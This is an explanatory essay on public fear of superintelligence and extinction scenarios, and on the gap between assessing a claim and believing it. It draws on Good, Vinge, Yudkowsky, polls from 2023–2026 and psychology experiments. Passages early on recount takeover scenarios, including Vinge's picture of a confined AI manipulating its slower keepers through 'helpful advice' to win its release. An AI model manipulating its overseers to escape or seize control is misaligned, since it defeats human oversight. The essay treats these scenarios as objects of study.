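# Fear of far-future AI scenarios, and the difference between believing an idea and assessing it

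## What the scenarios say and how a reaction to them can be too strong or too weak

Since the middle of the twentieth century, mathematicians, novelists and computer scientists have described futures in which machines outthink people and humans are no longer in charge. The usual name for such a machine is a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. Some of these futures are very good, but others end in human extinction or in a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. Writers on the subject call the danger of either of these two outcomes an existential risk. People who think about these ideas sometimes find that their feelings don't match their judgement. A person may put the chance of catastrophe very low and still lie awake over it, or put it high and feel almost nothing.

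### The scenarios

The best-known early statement is the British statistician I. J. Good's 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good imagined a machine that beats the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine than any person could, that machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first such machine within the twentieth century. He wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but others have since doubted this. The argument needs the further premise that each machine is clever enough to find the next improvement, however hard the improvements become.

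Good (1962) had already sketched a way to get there, starting with a machine that has no more native intelligence than a lizard. With a far bigger budget, it should then be possible to build the equal of a human baby, and with slightly more money, the equal of a baby Newton. The builders would educate that machine, explain to it how it is built, and have it design a larger and cheaper successor.

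Good's 1965 abstract opens by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, so he presented the machine first as a way to save humanity. He gave the danger half a sentence, writing that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The organism.earth web page *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* quotes the sentence without the proviso. Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) traces the worry about control to Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage.

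The word "singularity" is widely used today mostly because of Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) built on Good's runaway to argue that once minds greater than human ones drive progress, people can no longer foresee what happens, and their models of the world stop working. A technological singularity in this sense is a supposed point at which machines improve themselves so fast that nobody can predict the future beyond it. Vinge also allowed that greater-than-human minds could arise through computer networks, links between brains and computers, or biology. He reported that science-fiction writers were already running into "an opaque wall across the future", because settings they had once placed millions of years ahead now seemed to lie just beyond a point in the near future.

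Vinge considered that the singularity might never come. He noted that if single neurons compute far more than most researchers supposed, the hardware of 1992 could be ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain, and progress might level off before machines could produce one. But he thought that if the singularity could happen, it would, because no government or company could risk leaving the advantage to a rival.

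Vinge also doubted that confining the machine would work. He compared it to a prisoner in a house who can communicate only in a limited way with masters who think a million times more slowly. Over years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to bring about their release. He doubted strict built-in rules too, because rules tight enough to be safe would make the machine less able than an unrestricted competitor. He named human extinction as one possible outcome and added that it might not be the scariest, given how people treat animals.

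Later writers focused less on the machine's escape and more on its goals. *Book Review*, Aaronson's review of Tom Chivers's book about the people who worry most about AI, summarizes the idea with a line from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, whose point is that the AI feels neither hatred nor love for people but has other uses for their atoms. In this scenario, the machine pursues whatever it values, and unless its makers have taken extreme care to match those values to human ones, it destroys humanity along the way, much as people destroyed the mammoths.

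These scenarios used to sound remote, and they are still often called "far-future", though not everyone now expects them to be far off. Short forecasts aren't new. The journalist Darrach (1970) reported that Marvin Minsky of MIT expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years, and genius-level intelligence a few months later. That period passed without such a machine, as did the century Good had given. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, a period that has not yet ended. In September 2026, some of the people building the technology said extinction was possible within a few years or a decade, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. Hopeful scenarios are circulating too. In *Import AI 458*, Clark (2026) printed an Oxford lecture on dealing with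 AI's success alongside a short story about a singularity that goes well.

### Future shock levels

In 1999 Yudkowsky proposed a scale of "future shock levels", from 0 to 4, in an early attempt to rank futures by how much they disturb the people who hear about them. The futurist Alvin Toffler had used the phrase "future shock" in his 1970 bestseller, *Future Shock*, for the stress and disorientation that people suffer from too much change in too short a time. Toffler said he had coined the term in a 1965 magazine article, but Gioia notes in *In 1970, Alvin Toffler Predicted the Rise of Future Shock* that Charles Weingartner and Neil Postman had used it in a talk to educators two years before that.

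Toffler modelled future shock on culture shock. A traveller arrives in a country where yes may mean no and a "fixed price" is open to bargaining, and the cues that guided him at home stop working. He can go home, but someone whose own society has changed around him can't, so Toffler thought future shock was worse. He called it a disease, though he conceded that no medical index listed it, and he held that the speed of change matters separately from its direction.

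Yudkowsky kept Toffler's word "shock" but applied it to people who have only heard about a change, rather than people living through it. The blog Documenting the Coming Singularity (2011) traces his scale to conversations with many kinds of futurists, in which he noticed that some groups found certain technologies too "far out" to consider. A person at level 0 is comfortable with the technology that already exists. Level 2 includes galactic exploration, level 3 includes building objects molecule by molecule, and level 4 includes superhuman intelligence. The order is based on those conversations, not on measurements.

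People used the levels to rank different things. Foresight Institute's *Yudkowsky's scale of future shock levels* told readers to look for the level they could face with "calm acceptance", and said they had probably picked correctly if lower levels seemed boring and higher ones looked flaky. That test mixes a feeling, boredom, with a judgment about whether a claim is credible. In a mailing-list reply of October 2000, Yudkowsky complained that almost everyone was using the scale to describe what fascinated them. He had meant it to show what a person could take in stride, regardless of what that person knew.

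*Shock Levels are Point Estimates*, a post on the rationalist forum LessWrong, offers a third reading, in which the levels are beliefs. It notes that people who read about the future mostly move up the scale, although a rational person's estimates should not drift in a direction that the person can predict. Anyone who expects to raise an estimate later should raise it now. The post explains the drift by saying that people picture a single most likely future and leave out anything with less than even odds.

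Suppose an ignorant forecaster gives a 20 per cent chance each to molecular manufacturing, faster-than-light travel, psychic powers and perpetual motion, while a better-informed one gives them 70, 8, 1 and 1 per cent. Both expect an average of 0.8 new technologies in total. But if each had to describe a single future, the ignorant forecaster would describe a world with none of the four, and the informed one would describe a world with molecular manufacturing and so appear to be at a higher level.

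The arithmetic is sound, but several commenters answered that it doesn't address a real problem with the scale. A shock level describes a person's composure, which can grow through exposure alone while the evidence stays the same. Someone who stands near a cliff edge every day for a month can confidently and rationally predict that they will fear heights less by the end, even though the cliff is just as dangerous as before. Another commenter, a former enthusiast for the singularity, was comfortable discussing even the wildest scenarios but didn't take that comfort as a reason to expect them. Yudkowsky's own message of 2000 supports the commenters.

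Shock is also different from fear of harm. The scale ranks futures by strangeness, so a superintelligence that cures every disease is on level 4 along with one that kills everybody. Yudkowsky, who devised the scale, was working at the time to bring about the singularity. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) set out the technologies and resources needed to reach it, and in a mailing-list reply of August 1999 he cheerfully remarked that "the whole thing will be over before anyone has time to panic". His later essay *Eutopia is Scary* compares a visitor to a good future with Benjamin Franklin brought to the modern world. Franklin would feel badly out of place, but his discomfort would not be evidence that the modern world is worse than his own.

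### Credence, belief and feeling

The quarrel over shock levels came from letting one number stand for several attitudes. A person can have at least three toward a scenario.

Assessment, the deliberate weighing of evidence and argument, ends in a credence, which is the probability from 0 to 1 that a person gives to a claim. Good was a Bayesian, someone who revises probabilities by a fixed rule as evidence comes in. According to Gizmodo, he gave the existence of God a small positive probability so that he could learn from new data if any arose. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability by a factor that depends on the evidence, so a prior of zero would stay at zero whatever the evidence. Someone can hold a credence for this reason for decades without changing his religious practice.

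To believe a claim is to take it as true in thought, feeling and action. The believer plans around it and is surprised when things turn out otherwise. People can believe a claim before they assess it. Darrach, who interviewed Minsky, briefly accepted the prediction of a genius machine within the decade, though he could not have defended any confidence in it. He smiled at his own "instant credulity", which he likened to being taken in by clever science fiction, and then checked the forecast with other people.

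A feeling here means an emotional reaction to the scenario, most often fear, with its dread, bodily alarm and wish to get away. Belief usually brings feeling with it, but feeling can also occur without belief, as when a film frightens us, and it responds to things that have no bearing on whether a claim is true. Vinge admitted that, despite his "rampant technological optimism", he would sometimes have been more comfortable viewing the singularity from a thousand years away instead of twenty. The extra distance would have eased his mind without making the outcome any better.

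### Fear above one's own judgement, and fear below it

Ruth, an invented example, is a school librarian who has spent a summer reading the arguments and the replies. She puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction in her lifetime at 1%. She thinks that chance is a scandal, and that it deserves a letter to her representative and some unease when the subject comes up. But a mental image of her children wakes her at three most mornings, and she has given up a course she wanted to take because she can't see the point of finishing it. If asked, she says at once that she is far more afraid than she thinks the matter calls for.

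Owen, who is also invented, writes accounting software. His credence in the same claim is 0.3, and he can defend that number for an hour. He considers it the most serious fact about the century and says that anyone with his credence ought to be alarmed, but he isn't alarmed himself and gets more upset about a parking fine.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is a real counterpart to Owen. When he first heard of AI risk in 2013, he laughed and asked whether it was like the film *I, Robot*. Further conversations and a book on superintelligence persuaded him that the argument was strong enough to take seriously and that the stakes were high, but emotionally the risk still felt abstract to him.

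Ruth's fear is too strong by her own judgement, and Owen's is too weak by his. The standard is a person's considered judgement, the one they reach after weighing the matter as well as they can and would still hold a week later when calm. It covers both how likely and how bad the outcome is and how much fear such an outcome deserves. Both are needed because no formula converts a probability into an amount of fear. If a neighbour shared Ruth's estimate of 0.01, thought a one per cent chance of everybody's death was worth some lost sleep, and lost some sleep, the neighbour's fear would match their judgement.

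This standard can't be applied to someone who has no settled view, and it detects large disagreements better than small ones. A person can also meet it without learning anything about AI, by changing their estimate to match their reaction. Ruth could conclude from her bad nights that the chance must be 0.3 after all, and Owen could conclude from his calm that it must be nearer 0.01.

For the same reason, the size of the real risk is a separate question. If the evidence, properly weighed, supports a probability near 0.3, Ruth's fear suits the danger better than her credence does (philosophers would say that it comes closer to fitting its object). Her fear is still stronger than her own judgement warrants, but her larger mistake is in her assessment. If the risk is instead negligible, a researcher with a credence of 0.5 and dread in proportion to it has made a serious error about machines,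 and soothing him would not correct it.

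## What surveys and clinicians report about belief, worry and behaviour

To count the real people who resemble Ruth and Owen, a pollster would have to ask each respondent three questions: how likely they think the catastrophe is, how afraid they are, and how much fear they think that likelihood deserves. Published polls include the first question and sometimes the second, so they can provide only rough limits on how common each mismatch is.

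### Polls on whether AI may destroy humanity

Yahoo/YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,770 US adults from 23 to 27 October 2025. Respondents rated how likely each of five predictions about AI was to come true "at some point in the future". For "AI will destroy humanity", 20% chose very likely and 34% somewhat likely (53% combined, because of rounding), while 32% chose not very likely and 14% not likely at all. The question set no deadline, so these figures group people who expect this within a few years with people who expect it centuries from now.

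The other answers in that poll suggest that many respondents had no settled view. 61% thought it likely that AI "will never surpass human intelligence", and 63% thought it likely that AI will become so intellectually advanced that humans can't control it. Those shares add up to 124%, so at least about a quarter of the sample called both predictions likely. Some of these respondents were probably agreeing with whatever prediction came next, although the two answers can be consistent. A machine might escape control without being more intelligent than people, or a respondent might take "somewhat likely" to mean a one-in-three chance. Only 47% expected AI to have a mostly negative effect on humanity, so at least 6% thought AI likely to destroy humanity but didn't call its effect mostly negative.

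Three polls from 2026 asked about the same danger in different words. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll for the online magazine The Argument. The news outlet Politico ran the second poll in September. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) summarizes it, and *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), from the blog SmarterArticles, gives its sample and the split of answers. The third is Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The table also includes a much larger survey that the polling company YouGov ran in 2023.

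| Poll | Date and sample | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 2023; 20,810 US adults | Concern that AI will cause the end of the human race | 19% very, 27% somewhat concerned |
| Yahoo/YouGov | October 2025; 1,770 US adults | Likelihood that AI will destroy humanity | 53% very or somewhat likely |
| The Argument, in Jain | 29 May to 3 June 2026; 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
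| Politico, in SmarterArticles | 13 to 15 September 2026; 2,064 US adults | Size of the risk that advanced AI will someday destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 30 September 2026 (release date); US adults | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% very, 35% somewhat concerned |

Differences in wording probably explain much of the range in results, from 27% to 73%. Quinnipiac asked about something that "could potentially" threaten survival, and a person with a credence of 0.01 can sensibly be somewhat concerned. Ruth would be among the 73%. The Argument's 27% is about half the Yahoo/YouGov figure from seven months earlier, although both polls used the word "likely". It seems unlikely that a quarter of the country changed its mind in that time.

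Politico polled Americans days after AI researchers had issued public warnings, one of them in a widely shared resignation thread. News reports, including Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), rounded the poll's 63% to "about two-thirds". Landymore adds that 22% saw a very small risk or none, and that 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Trump voters. His headline describes most Americans as "terrified", but the question he reports was about the size of the risk, which someone can rate as significant without being afraid.

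Polls that repeat the same question are a better guide to change. The 46% that YouGov found in 2023 had fallen to 36% by late 2024, in a survey of 1,110 adults that MarketingProfs reported, though it was 49% among people who said they knew a great deal about AI. Concern then rose again, though not among everyone. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

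All these polls asked people to choose between verbal answers. In 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities instead asked Americans to estimate, as a number, the chance that AI causes human extinction this century. Its *AI surveys* gives the most common answer as around 1%, the median as 15% and the mean as 26%. A minority with very high estimates pulls the mean up. The verbal answers are imprecise by comparison, since a person whose estimate is 15% could call extinction "not very likely" in one poll and a "moderate" risk in another.

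### How much people worry from day to day

In the same research, Rethink Priorities estimated that 68% of US adults worried at most a little in daily life about AI's negative effects on themselves or on society. The median estimate of the chance of extinction was 15%, so at least half of adults put it at 15% or more. Because these two shares add up to at least 118%, at least 18% of US adults in 2023 must have belonged to both groups, giving extinction a chance of 15% or more while worrying at most a little about AI in daily life.

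Nobody asked those people whether they think their credence ought to alarm them, as Owen does, so it is unclear whether they are like him. Someone who thinks a 15% chance of extinction within the century warrants only occasional worry has no mismatch. There is also no similar minimum for people like Ruth, because the 32% who worried more than a little might all have had high estimates of extinction, or might have been thinking about jobs or faked videos.

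Political priorities show a similar pattern. In The Argument's poll, Jain reports, 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and 25% thought extinction likely but didn't name AI. That leaves about 2% who thought extinction likely and also put AI in their top two. The article's headline claim that the others "don't care" is too strong, because voters could choose only two issues and may care about many more. Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs suggest that the danger stays theoretical for people until they see AI affect their own lives. In a January poll of 8,559 people by Blue Rose Research (2026), AI ranked 29th of 39 issues by importance, although it had climbed more than any other issue over the previous year.

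Even people who express concern when asked may not think of AI unprompted. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that campaigns on existential risks, asked people to write down three possible causes of human extinction by 2100. Rethink Priorities reports that about 7% of the American and 11% of the Dutch respondents included AI. The 46% who expressed concern to YouGov were asked about AI directly, and at least four other possible causes concerned more people. In a later YouGov survey, 41% were concerned that some technology would end the human race (only 14% were very concerned), while 84% were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation.

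Polls that ask directly about feelings mostly find mild ones. Between 31 March and 2 April, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adults to pick any words that described how they felt about advances in AI, and 54% picked "cautious" and 47% "concerned". The warnings of September seem to have had little effect on expectations about ordinary life. In a Quinnipiac University poll at the end of that month, 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, about the same as in March.

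### What people do

If people acted on the belief that AI will probably destroy humanity, some might stop using it. In October 2025, Yahoo/YouGov found that 58% of adults had used a chatbot such as ChatGPT. Of those users, about a third used chatbots frequently or every day, and 85% found them helpful. By the same arithmetic as before, at least 11% of adults had used a chatbot and also thought AI likely to destroy humanity.

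This combination is weak evidence for SmarterArticles' conclusion that the belief has very little effect on the people who hold it. Asking a chatbot factual questions, which 41% of users listed among their main uses, makes no noticeable difference to whether anyone builds a superintelligence, and users would lose something by refusing to ask. Similarly, a person can sincerely fear climate change and still drive to work.

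One poll gives weak evidence that some people who worry about AI avoid using it. YouGov (2026) found in March that 71% of people who called themselves very liberal had ever used AI, compared with 61% of the very conservative. But only 18% of the very liberal used it regularly, compared with 28% of the very conservative. Liberals are also the group whose concern about extinction has grown. Their less regular use could come from that concern, dislike of the companies, or the kind of work they do. To distinguish these explanations, a pollster would have to compare worried and unworried people with the same politics.

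Joining a protest is a more demanding test of belief than changing a chatbot habit. On 28 February 2026, around 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. PauseAI, one of the two groups behind the march, called it the largest protest yet about AI safety. SmarterArticles treats the headcount as the best measure of the gap between belief and action, and says of the September warnings that belief rose and behaviour did not. The march isn't evidence for the claim about the warnings, because it took place in Britain more than six months before the American poll. It does show that few people had gone as far as marching by then. Far more people favour a policy when they only have to say so in a survey. Quinnipiac University Poll found 86% in favour of making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development.

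The evidence on how fear of AI affects savings, study and family plans is anecdotal. In *Dear AI — so how, exactly, are you going to kill us?*, published in the Chicago Sun-Times, Steinberg mentions one neighbour who is very worried and another who is storing freeze-dried food. According to SmarterArticles, Jacob Coxon, the researcher who wrote the resignation thread, told the BBC that colleagues were quietly making contingency plans and that some had looked at rural property. Storing food and looking for rural property make sense as preparation for a breakdown of supplies or public order, but much less sense as preparation for extinction, as Steinberg notices when he asks whether AI is going to eat all the food. Such behaviour can therefore be good evidence that people are afraid without indicating much about which scenario they fear. Nobody knows how many people have stopped saving, left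 a course or put off having children because of AI.

### What parents and therapists described in autumn 2026

*Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026), a CNN article, describes how Molly Kinder had just left her four-year-old at school in Washington, DC, one September morning when she saw AI insiders' posts about human extinction on her phone and stopped in the street. Kinder is a former Brookings Institution researcher who runs an organisation concerned with AI's effect on jobs, so the subject wasn't new to her. She said she "immediately reacted to it as a mother", and she cleared her schedule.

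Her account shows that this reaction can hit a well-informed person within seconds, and that thinking of one's own children can trigger it when years of policy work had not. It can't show how common the reaction is, because journalists look for people with striking stories. It also leaves open whether her fear was too strong by her own standard, since a mother who believes extinction is a real possibility may think that stopping in the street was exactly right.

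Therapists reported a change in what clients talk about. *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* (Coleman, 2026) collects therapists' remarks to other publications. Candice Thompson, who practises in Silicon Valley, told the New York Times that fears about AI had become a regular part of her working day, including among clients who don't work in technology, and that she had "never seen an existential threat like this" in her career. Another therapist, Mark Wilkes, used the phrase "techistential dread" in the Deseret News to describe the disorientation of not knowing whether a new advance will help people or hurt them.

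Therapists see people who have sought help, and Thompson practises in the region where many of the AI companies are. Clients also talk about whatever was in the news that week, and a therapist who has noticed a theme is likely to listen for it. The reports may still be accurate, but clients could talk more about AI without more people being anxious, if those who used to worry about a pandemic or a war now worry about AI instead. Coleman expects the number of such clients to grow exponentially, but gives no count to support this.

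Clinicians have one advantage over pollsters because they can find out whether a client is sleeping, how long the fear has lasted, and whether the client thinks it excessive, which is the third question needed for a count. Many people presumably see a therapist about a fear because they think it excessive. If clinics recorded the answers for every new client, before and after a month like September 2026, researchers could learn much more about cases like Ruth's from the notes than from striking quotations.

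### Fear of extinction and fear of losing work or purpose

Much of what newspapers call AI anxiety has nothing to do with extinction. Futurism's *People Being Replaced by AI Are Suffering a Deep Sense of Worthlessness* describes how past clients and readers of Elaine Ryan, a psychologist in Ireland, ask where they now fit and what they have to offer that AI doesn't. Ryan thinks AI stirs up old beliefs such as "I'm not good enough". A person with this fear could be certain that humanity will survive and might feel no better. Wilkes's term "techistential dread" covers both Ryan's clients and Kinder.

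People can fear that AI will cause human extinction without fearing for their own jobs. In the late-2024 survey that MarketingProfs reported, 36% were concerned about the end of the human race, and 72% were not concerned that AI would cost them their job or some of their hours, so at least 8% were concerned about extinction but not about their own work. The two fears can also move in opposite directions. In a later YouGov poll, concern about extinction was higher than in March 2025, while the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their own industry had fallen.

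By 2026, worry about AI's effect on work was widespread. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found in March that 70% of respondents expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56% in April 2025. The Center Square's *Poll* (2026) found in June that about 70% of 2,585 registered voters were at least somewhat concerned that AI could replace them at work. In late 2024, 28% or fewer were concerned for their own work, although the questions and samples differ.

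Fears about work are easier to compare with events, but the comparison can mislead. In Axios' *Youth poll* (2026), 27% of Americans aged 18 to 34 believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job to AI. Axios notes that research puts the actual share of lost jobs lower. But one dismissed worker may have fifty acquaintances in that age group who can all truthfully answer yes, so the 27% doesn't prove that young people exaggerate.

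Many fears about AI also fall between job loss and human extinction. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, though "harm" could mean anything from a bad medical decision to a massacre. When a Quinnipiac University poll asked people to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about AI agents doing so by themselves. Clearer Thinking, which runs online studies of psychology and reasoning, avoided this ambiguity by asking Americans about sixteen concerns one at a time. The possible suffering of AI systems ranked last by a clear margin.

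The distinction matters in practice to campaigners. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a 2025 paper on how to talk to the public about AI risk, describes a test of messages on 1,063 people in which existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, and jobs and children were the strongest. The paper attributes this to people avoiding thoughts of death, underestimating exponential growth and finding nothing in an extinction story that refers to themselves. The test measured how well messages mobilized people, so a message could fail it and still frighten them. Kinder's reaction complicates the ranking, because for her extinction and children were the same subject.

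### Two questionnaires on AI anxiety

Psychologists have built scales meant to measure anxiety about AI more carefully than a single poll question can. A widely used one, by Wang and Wang (2022), has 21 items in four groups. Eight items concern learning, such as anxiety about having to master an AI product's functions. Six come under job replacement, though several are about becoming lazy or dependent. Three are about finding humanoid robots scary or intimidating. The remaining four cover misuse, unspecified problems, robots becoming autonomous, and AI that malfunctions and gets out of control.

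Only the last two of those items resemble the scenarios of Good and Vinge, and none mentions extinction. An office worker who dreads new software could score high without having heard of superintelligence, while Owen might score low. A researcher would therefore learn little about fear of extinction from the total score.

A 2024 survey in *Frontiers in Psychiatry* seems, from its title, closer to the subject. Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues surveyed 300 people in Saudi Arabia online about "existential anxiety" over AI. They reported fear of death in 96% of participants, anxiety about the unpredictability of fate in 86.3%, a sense of emptiness in 79%, anxiety about meaninglessness in 92.7%, guilt over possible AI catastrophes in 87.7%, and fear of condemnation over ethical dilemmas in 93%.

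These six headings match those the theologian Paul Tillich used in 1952 to describe the anxiety of being human. In that tradition, "existential" refers to a person's own existence, not to existential risk. Fear of death in Tillich's sense is fear of one's own death, which people had long before computers. Fate could cover almost anything. Emptiness and meaninglessness are close to what Ryan hears from her clients. Guilt over a catastrophe concerns something closest to the extinction scenarios, but guilt isn't fear, and a catastrophe can leave most people alive.

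The percentages are also too high to be very useful. If 96% of a sample has a fear, the item barely distinguishes anxious people from everyone else, and people who choose to complete an online form about AI anxiety may not be typical of the population. The results are hard to reconcile with Rethink Priorities' estimate that 68% of Americans worried at most a little, though the two countries may differ. A clinician could not use the survey to estimate how many people lie awake worrying about superintelligence.

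### Nuclear war in the 1980s

People had faced the possibility of human extinction before AI. *People's Reactions to Nuclear War*, a 1987 paper by the psychologist Susan Fiske, reviewed research on how ordinary American adults reacted to the possibility of nuclear war. Most thought such a war was possible, though not very likely, and did not expect to survive it. Yet they seldom thought about it and reported little worry. When they pictured it, they tended to imagine ruined buildings more than suffering people. Most favoured a freeze on nuclear weapons, but very few did anything to bring one about.

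These responses closely resemble the AI polls. In both cases, many people acknowledge the danger, few worry about it daily, restrictions have broad support and few people march. This counts against the idea that Americans can't mean what they tell pollsters about AI, because people gave similar answers when their government and its enemy each already had thousands of nuclear warheads. It seems ordinary for people to rarely think about a possible catastrophe they can't do much about. Fiske found that people who became activists were more likely to believe that citizens could make a difference.

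The comparison with fear of nuclear war in the 1980s has limits. AI is also a helpful product on people's phones, and its usefulness may calm them in a way that a missile never could. People in the 1980s also knew what a nuclear explosion looked like and that nuclear bombs had destroyed two cities, whereas a respondent who tells a pollster today that AI will destroy humanity may have no particular event in mind.

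## Assessing a claim and believing it

Someone who tells a pollster that AI will probably destroy humanity may have weighed the arguments for months, or may have first heard the idea that morning and found it easy to agree with. The pollster records the same answer either way. Other people assess a claim, find no fault in the argument for it, and still live as if it were false.

### Belief before assessment

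Descartes thought that people first understand a statement and then decide whether to accept it. Spinoza thought that understanding a statement already involves accepting it, and that rejecting it takes a further step. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert realized that experiments could help decide between these views. If Spinoza was right, interrupting people at the right moment should leave them believing statements they have just learned are false, but should not weaken their belief in true ones.

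Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993), in *You can't not believe everything you read*, tested this with two reports of robberies. The text crawled across a screen, and its colour showed which statements were true and which were false. In one report the false statements made the crime sound worse, and in the other they made it sound less serious. Some participants only had to read, while others also had to watch a string of digits and respond to every 5. Everyone then recommended a prison sentence for each robber.

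| Participants | False statements made the crime sound worse | False statements excused the crime | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 7.03 years | 6.03 years | 1.00 year |
| Reading and watching for 5s | 11.15 years | 5.83 years | 5.32 years |

The distracted participants gave one robber nearly twice the sentence of the other because of statements marked on screen as false. In a third experiment, participants judged a student under time pressure rather than distraction, and the result was similar.

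Three years earlier, Gilbert and two colleagues had found that interruption made people take false statements for true, but not true statements for false. This is evidence against the explanation that distracted people forget which statements were in which colour, since forgetting should produce both mistakes. But some of the statements in that earlier work defined words in a language the participants didn't know, like "a monishna is a star". Learning that this is false tells someone almost nothing, since a monishna could still be nearly anything else.

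Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005), in *Believe It or Not*, suspected that this was the reason for the asymmetry. Some statements tell us a lot when they are false. Learning that a man can't read tells us about some of his difficulties, whereas learning that he doesn't juggle knives tells us little, because almost nobody does. Interrupting people made them worse at remembering that a statement was false, but only when its falsity told them little. In a second experiment, participants read a statement and then had to decide quickly whether a string of letters was a word. When the statement implied the word, they were faster if they knew the statement was true than if they knew it was false or had no information either way. If they had accepted every statement as soon as they understood it, the unlabelled ones should have helped as much as the true ones. People can apparently understand a statement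 without either believing or rejecting it.

Information can affect judgement even when it is labelled as false. Pantazi, Klein and Kissine (2020), in *Is justice blind or myopic?*, gave similar crime reports to mock jurors and professional judges, and the statements labelled as false influenced both groups' decisions and memory. They propose that people attend to information but neglect its quality. Gilbert's theory requires a reader to accept a statement first and then fail to reject it, but a reader can neglect a statement's quality without doing so. The researchers had earlier found the same bias in readers who had no second task to distract them, which also fits their explanation better than Gilbert's.

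It is uncertain how far this applies to claims about AI. Learning that "AI will kill everyone within ten years" is false tells us little, because almost every other future remains possible, so the exception that Hasson and colleagues found offers a distracted reader little protection. But the experiments measured judgments of strangers a few minutes after reading, and the participants had no knowledge of their own to check the text against. The results make it plausible that someone scrolling through a phone will be moved by a claim they would reject at a desk, but they don't show that the effect lasts. The journalist Darrach's "instant credulity" about a genius machine ended once he checked with other people.

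### Declining a conclusion one cannot refute

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander begins *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013) with a friend in business who couldn't find recruits with the basic skill of believing arguments, which meant accepting the conclusion of a valid argument even if it was unpopular or inconvenient. Alexander thought most people are better off without this skill.

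His main example was Immanuel Velikovsky, whose books proposed a new account of ancient history based on near-collisions between planets. Alexander found Velikovsky convincing, then found the critics convincing, and then changed his mind again when he read the replies to the critics. He concluded that he could not tell good arguments from bad ones in ancient history, so there was no use asking which had convinced him. The phrase "learned helplessness" comes from experiments in which animals that could not escape electric shocks stopped trying to.

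Bayes' rule supports him. The evidence is that the reader has met an argument for the claim and can't answer it. If the reader would meet such an argument for nine in ten true claims in the field and nine in ten false ones, a prior credence of 1% should stay at 1%. If the reader would meet one for nine in ten true claims but only three in ten false ones, the odds triple and the credence should rise to about 2.9%. An expert who is seldom fooled should raise their credence much more on hearing the same argument.

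A person who reasons like this has assessed both the argument and their own ability to judge it. They can honestly hold a low credence while admitting that they have no rebuttal. Owen differs because his credence is already high but his feelings don't match it. The two cases can look alike from the outside. Alexander noticed that the cleverest people he knew had no good answer to the argument that we probably live in a computer simulation, yet none of them lived as if it were true. Some may have had a low credence, and others a high one that they ignored.

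An obvious objection is that people who always refuse to believe strange conclusions will never learn of a new danger. Alexander largely agrees. He limits his own helplessness to subjects that he knows little about and that are notorious for deceptive arguments. He is glad that some people still take odd arguments seriously, since they find out when the accepted view is wrong.

A second difficulty is that the advice sends people back to their prior credence, which for most of them means whatever specialists accept. In 2013 someone could dismiss extinction by AI on those grounds. A reader who defers to specialists now can still end up with a low credence, but hardly a negligible one. In the survey behind *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 77% of AI experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. They disagreed about how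 urgent the matter was, since 42% agreed that AI with general human-level ability is too far away to be worth worrying about, so at least 19% must have agreed with both statements. In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a later survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems.

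### Professed and half-understood beliefs

People sometimes say they believe a claim because they think they should. The philosopher Daniel Dennett wrote of "belief in belief", the conviction that believing in God is good, which a person can hold without believing in God. Yudkowsky illustrated the phrase in a 2007 essay with Carl Sagan's story of a man who says there is a dragon in his garage. When a visitor asks to see the dragon, the man says it is invisible. When the visitor suggests listening for its breathing or putting flour on the floor to show its footprints, the man says it makes no sound and leaves no prints. He knows in advance which results he will have to explain away, so he must expect the same results as the owner of an empty garage. Yudkowsky concluded that such a man believes he ought to believe in the dragon, and probably mistakes this for believing in it.

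Similar pressures affect what people say about AI. Someone whose friends treat taking the risk seriously as a sign of intelligence may say "20%" and feel sincere, though their expectations haven't changed. Someone else, in a university department that finds the subject embarrassing, may say "basically zero" and still be uneasy about it. Yudkowsky's test, which is to ask what would surprise them, works poorly here because people who put the chance of extinction this century at 20% and at zero expect much the same from next week. Their behavior is ambiguous too, as the evidence on chatbot use showed.

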